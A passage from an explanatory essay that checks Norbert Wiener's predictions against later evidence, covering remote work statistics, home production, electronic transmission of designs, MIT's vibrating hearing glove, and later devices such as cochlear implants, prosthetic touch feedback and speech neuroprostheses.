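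He presented this as something people could already do, so there is no predicted date to check. In 1948 RCA had used its Ultrafax system to send all 1,047 pages of *Gone with the Wind* across Washington in under two and a half minutes, or about seven pages a second. But Ultrafax never became a commercial service, and the first transatlantic telephone cable did not open until 1956.

The Sydney Opera House comes close to a test of the idea. Jørn Utzon was still working in Denmark when construction began in 1959. He moved to Sydney in 1963, left in 1966 after a dispute with the government, and never went back to Australia. In 1999 he agreed to design changes to the building, and he worked from Europe while his son and a Sydney architect dealt with the site. This was very much the arrangement Wiener had described about fifty years earlier. A room Utzon redesigned this way opened in 2004.

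### Working from home

Ordinary office workers now work remotely, as Wiener's architect did. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Americans worked about 26% of their paid days at home in July 2026. Over the previous year, 12% of full-time employees worked entirely at home, 26% split the week between home and the workplace, and 62% were always on site.

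The true share may be lower. Decker (2026) points out in *How Many People Work From Home?* that surveys conducted in person or by phone give smaller figures than online ones. An earlier figure from the same online survey was 28.7% of days, while the American Time Use Survey gave 19.8% of days and the Current Population Survey gave 14.3% of hours, or about one in seven. People who answer online surveys may be more likely to have jobs they can do on a computer.

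Wiener's argument doesn't explain why this took so long. By 2010 many office workers had a laptop and a fast connection at home, but most still commuted. Then the pandemic forced employers to try remote work all at once. Barrero and colleagues calculate that this permanently increased working from home by an amount equal to almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth. The technology was necessary, but habit and management delayed remote work for at least a decade after the technology was good enough.

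Messages have also replaced a good deal of contact inside offices. In *Remote Work from the Office*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) surveyed 1,835 American workers with college degrees and found that they spent about half of their office days entirely on video calls or working alone. Some of this was unavoidable because they had teammates elsewhere. At one large company, only four in ten employees had their whole team assigned to one office, compared with eight in ten before the pandemic. But 37% of those surveyed had attended at least one online meeting on their last office day with everyone in the same building.

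Most wage and salary workers still have to be where their work is, like the builders in Wiener's example, who have to be where the bricks are. In 2024–25, 63.1% could not work at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*.

### Cottage industry

Wiener also thought some manufacturing could move back into people's homes, now that small electric motors had replaced the factory steam engine. He concluded in chapter IX that "we are now in a position to return to cottage industry" where it was otherwise suitable.

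Home production mostly did not return. A weaver at home still needs someone to deliver the yarn, collect the cloth and check its quality, and a motor doesn't make any of that cheaper. In the 1940s, American regulators also banned paid home production in seven trades, including women's clothing and knitted outerwear, because they could not enforce the minimum wage in thousands of homes. They lifted the last of the other bans in the 1980s, but the one on women's clothing remained.

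Home work came back in the industries that handle information. Barrero and colleagues find it most common in finance, technology, and professional and business services. Sending an insurance claim to an employee's home and back costs almost nothing, while yarn always cost more to move. Wiener was therefore partly right about the outcome, but he attributed it to the motor, and his own argument about the architect explains it much better.

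Wiener himself had noticed another obstacle, which was that the factory system began before the machines did, as a way to impose discipline on people who worked at home and to keep up standards. Employers who call people back to the office today usually talk about mentoring and creativity, but some of them surely also want to see who is working. They have had limited success. Emanuel and Harrington report that people come in about one day a week less than the rules require.

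### Sending the design instead of the object

Manufacturers now send designs for objects electronically, as Wiener's architect sent his plans. Nvidia designs its processors in California and sends the finished design as a file to TSMC, which makes the chips in Taiwan. Engineers still call this step "tape-out" because they used to deliver the design on magnetic tape. In 2014 NASA sent the file for a ratchet wrench to the International Space Station, where a 3D printer made it in about four hours. Sending a file can replace a shipment only if the right machine and material are already at the destination, and in this case a rocket had delivered the printer and the plastic earlier.

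The movement of goods and people has grown even as communication has become cheaper. The World Trade Organization estimates that the volume of world trade is about 45 times what it was in 1950. Airlines carried some 31 million passengers that year and now carry about 5 billion a year. Growing incomes and cheaper transport explain much of this, but communication helped too, because a company that can send its designs to Taiwan has more reason to buy its chips there and fly them home. Messages can still save an architect a trip, but they can also lead to many trips that nobody would otherwise have made.

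### The hearing glove

Wiener applied the same idea to the senses. He reasoned that if hearing speech means receiving a message, the message might reach a deaf person's brain by another route. From 1948 a group at MIT worked on a device that turned speech into vibrations on the fingers. Wiener's colleague Jerome Wiesner proposed it after a visit to Bell Laboratories, and a graduate student, Leon Levine, worked out the details. The press called the device Wiener's, but *On Disability and Cybernetics* (Mills, 2011) shows that he neither invented it nor contributed to its engineering.

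The device, nicknamed Felix, worked in four steps:

1. A microphone picked up the speech, and filters split it into five frequency bands. According to Witcher and Washington, in *Sensory Replacement*, each band carried about the same energy, averaged over ordinary speech.
2. A circuit measured the envelope of each band, which is the slow rise and fall of its loudness.
3. Each envelope controlled the strength of a steady vibration at 300 cycles per second, a frequency that skin feels easily.
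4. Each vibration went to one finger.

If e(t) is the envelope of a band at time t, its finger therefore felt

e(t) × sin(2π × 300t).

An "s" has most of its energy at high frequencies, and an "oo" at low ones. During the word "soup", the finger for the highest band would buzz first, then a finger for a low band, and then all the buzzing would stop briefly for the "p".

This discards nearly all of the sound. Wiener justified it with Bell's Vocoder, a machine for squeezing more calls into a telephone cable. It had shown that speech remains recognizable when a listener gets only the envelopes of about five bands, imposed on quite arbitrary sounds. The reason is that people make speech by moving their lips, tongue and jaw, which are slow compared with sound waves. A signal needs two measurements for each cycle of its highest frequency. Telephone speech goes up to about 3,000 cycles per second,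 so it needs 6,000 measurements a second. If no envelope varies faster than 25 cycles per second, the five together need

5 × 2 × 25 = 250,

or about a twenty-fourth as many. Wiener put the remaining information at no more than a tenth to a hundredth of the original.

Wiener thought this editing was essential because touch takes in much less information per second than hearing. The filters, which he called an "artificial external cortex", would do work that the brain normally does after the sound arrives. The wearer would then have to learn what the patterns meant, much as people learn to drive a car.

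### Twelve words

The best result Wiener reported was six errors in 80 trials with a vocabulary of twelve simple words, or 92.5% correct, when guessing would give about 8%. Pickett's *Tests of Tactual Speech Transmission* gives 91% after short practice. The patterns clearly carried some information about speech, but twelve words are a very easy test. A wearer who knows the list may need to notice only a hiss or the number of syllables, and in a vocabulary of thousands many words would feel alike.

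Helen Keller, the deaf-blind writer, tried the device in March 1950. She could recognize the tone and tempo of some vibrations but could not make out the words. According to Mills, Levine and Wiesner had also concluded that it did not transmit enough of the speech. Levine thought its most important use was to help deaf people correct their own voices.

Wiener cared about this use too. People learn to speak by hearing themselves, and he compared a deaf speaker to someone who starts to shout because the telephone doesn't carry his own voice back to his ear. When a deaf-blind man named Leo Sablosky practiced with the device for a day in 1949, the MIT group reported that his speech began to improve immediately. The idea is sensible, but a one-day trial with one man is weak evidence for it.

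The project stopped in 1951. Mills attributes this to a falling-out between Wiener, Wiesner and other members of the laboratory, while Witcher and Washington blame the "press of other work". Both may be true, since people writing a laboratory report would be unlikely to mention a quarrel. Witcher and Washington built a successor that pushed six pins against one fingertip in the layout of a Braille letter, but its patterns were inconsistent. By October 1956, another laboratory report, also titled *Sensory Replacement*, suggested returning to something closer to the original arrangement.

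Using more fingers did not solve the problem. Pickett tested a device that used ten bands and ten fingers. Two people could tell "s" from "t" almost every time, but they could tell "p" from "b" only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "P" and "b" also look the same on the lips, so the device was weakest on a distinction that lip-readers would want help with.

The skin can do better than this. Some deaf-blind people follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat (the Tadoma method), and in one study skilled users identified about 80% of the important words in everyday sentences. In 2018 a group including Charlotte Reed and Hong Tan gave each of 39 English speech sounds its own pattern on 24 vibrators along the forearm. After one to four hours of training, participants identified 86% of the sounds. But a computer has to recognize the speech sounds before it can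 send these patterns, and a computer that can do that can usually also show the words on a phone screen. Wiener had objected to visible speech because the equipment wasn't portable and it made heavy demands on the eyes. Phones are portable, and for most deaf people text is useful enough to justify the demands on their eyes.

Touch still matters for people who can't see a screen. *Come on Feel the Noise* describes a glove from Nottingham Trent University for people who are both deaf and blind. Tiny motors in its yarn turn speech, alarms and doorbells into vibrations on the fingers.

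Mills also criticizes the project's aim. Wiener defined deafness by exclusion from spoken conversation and called deaf people's voices "grotesque and harsh". He said little about sign language, which already gave many deaf people fluent conversation without a machine. The criticism is fair, since Wiener claimed to be studying communication in general.

### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant processes sound much as the glove does. It splits the sound into bands, measures their envelopes, and uses these to set the strength of electrical pulses sent to as many as 22 electrodes inside the cochlea, the part of the inner ear where the hearing nerve begins. High-frequency bands go to electrodes near the cochlea's entrance and low-frequency bands to electrodes deeper in, matching where a healthy ear detects those frequencies. Blake Wilson and colleagues showed in 1991 that patients understood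 far more speech with a method of this kind than with their existing processors. More than a million people have received implants, and many of them can talk on the telephone.

Wiener was right about how little information speech needs. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues divided speech into frequency bands and replaced the sound in each with noise that kept only its envelope, the changes in loudness over time. After some practice, people with normal hearing understood sentences almost perfectly with just four bands. This approach works well in a quiet room but much less well in a crowd or for music. Wiener had deliberately left music out, and many people with cochlear implants still find it disappointing.

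Wiener chose the wrong place to deliver the signal when he sent it to the skin instead of the hearing nerve. An implant sends a crude version of what the hearing nerve used to carry, so someone who went deaf as an adult can rely on a lifetime of listening. Adults who were born deaf and receive an implant late usually understand much less speech with it, which suggests that the earlier learning matters a great deal. A glove wearer has to learn a new code through touch, which blurs the signal. But the glove was a reasonable choice in 1948, because surgeons first stimulated a deaf patient's hearing nerve with an implanted device in 1957. An implant also can't help someone whose hearing nerve is missing.

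### Breathing, limbs and speech

One of Wiener's lesser-known proposals was right about the device as well. In 1954 he suggested an artificial lung timed by signals in a paralyzed patient's weakened breathing muscles. The patient's brain would control the machine and keep the muscles in practice. Many hospital ventilators now start each breath when they detect the patient trying to inhale, and one that follows the diaphragm's electrical activity has been on sale since 2007.

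Wiener also wanted artificial limbs to send sensations back to their owners. In *God and Golem* he described an artificial hand with pressure gauges in its fingers, which would drive vibrators on the skin of the stump. In 2021 researchers in Pittsburgh tested whether a sense of touch helped a paralyzed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain. When they also stimulated the area of his brain that senses touch, the median time he took to pick up and move objects fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. As with hearing, the signal went directly to the nervous system instead of through another patch of skin.

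Surgeons can also preserve some of the body's own feedback by reconnecting pairs of opposing leg muscles during an amputation, so that one muscle stretches when the other contracts. In a 2024 study at MIT, seven people who had this operation used a powered leg controlled by those muscles. Their top walking speed was 41% higher than that of seven people with conventional amputations.

Researchers have since built something like the hearing glove in reverse, for people who can hear but can't speak. In 2025 a team at the University of California, Davis, described an implant for a man whose speech had become almost unintelligible because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Its 256 electrodes recorded activity in the part of his brain that controls the movements of speech, and a computer turned this into a voice. Listeners transcribing the voice got almost 60% of the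 words right, compared with 4% when he spoke without the implant. An earlier version, which produced text, was 97.5% accurate with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but he had to wait for the computer to work out each sentence. The newer version produced the voice within about a fortieth of a second, fast enough for him to hear himself and change his intonation as he spoke.
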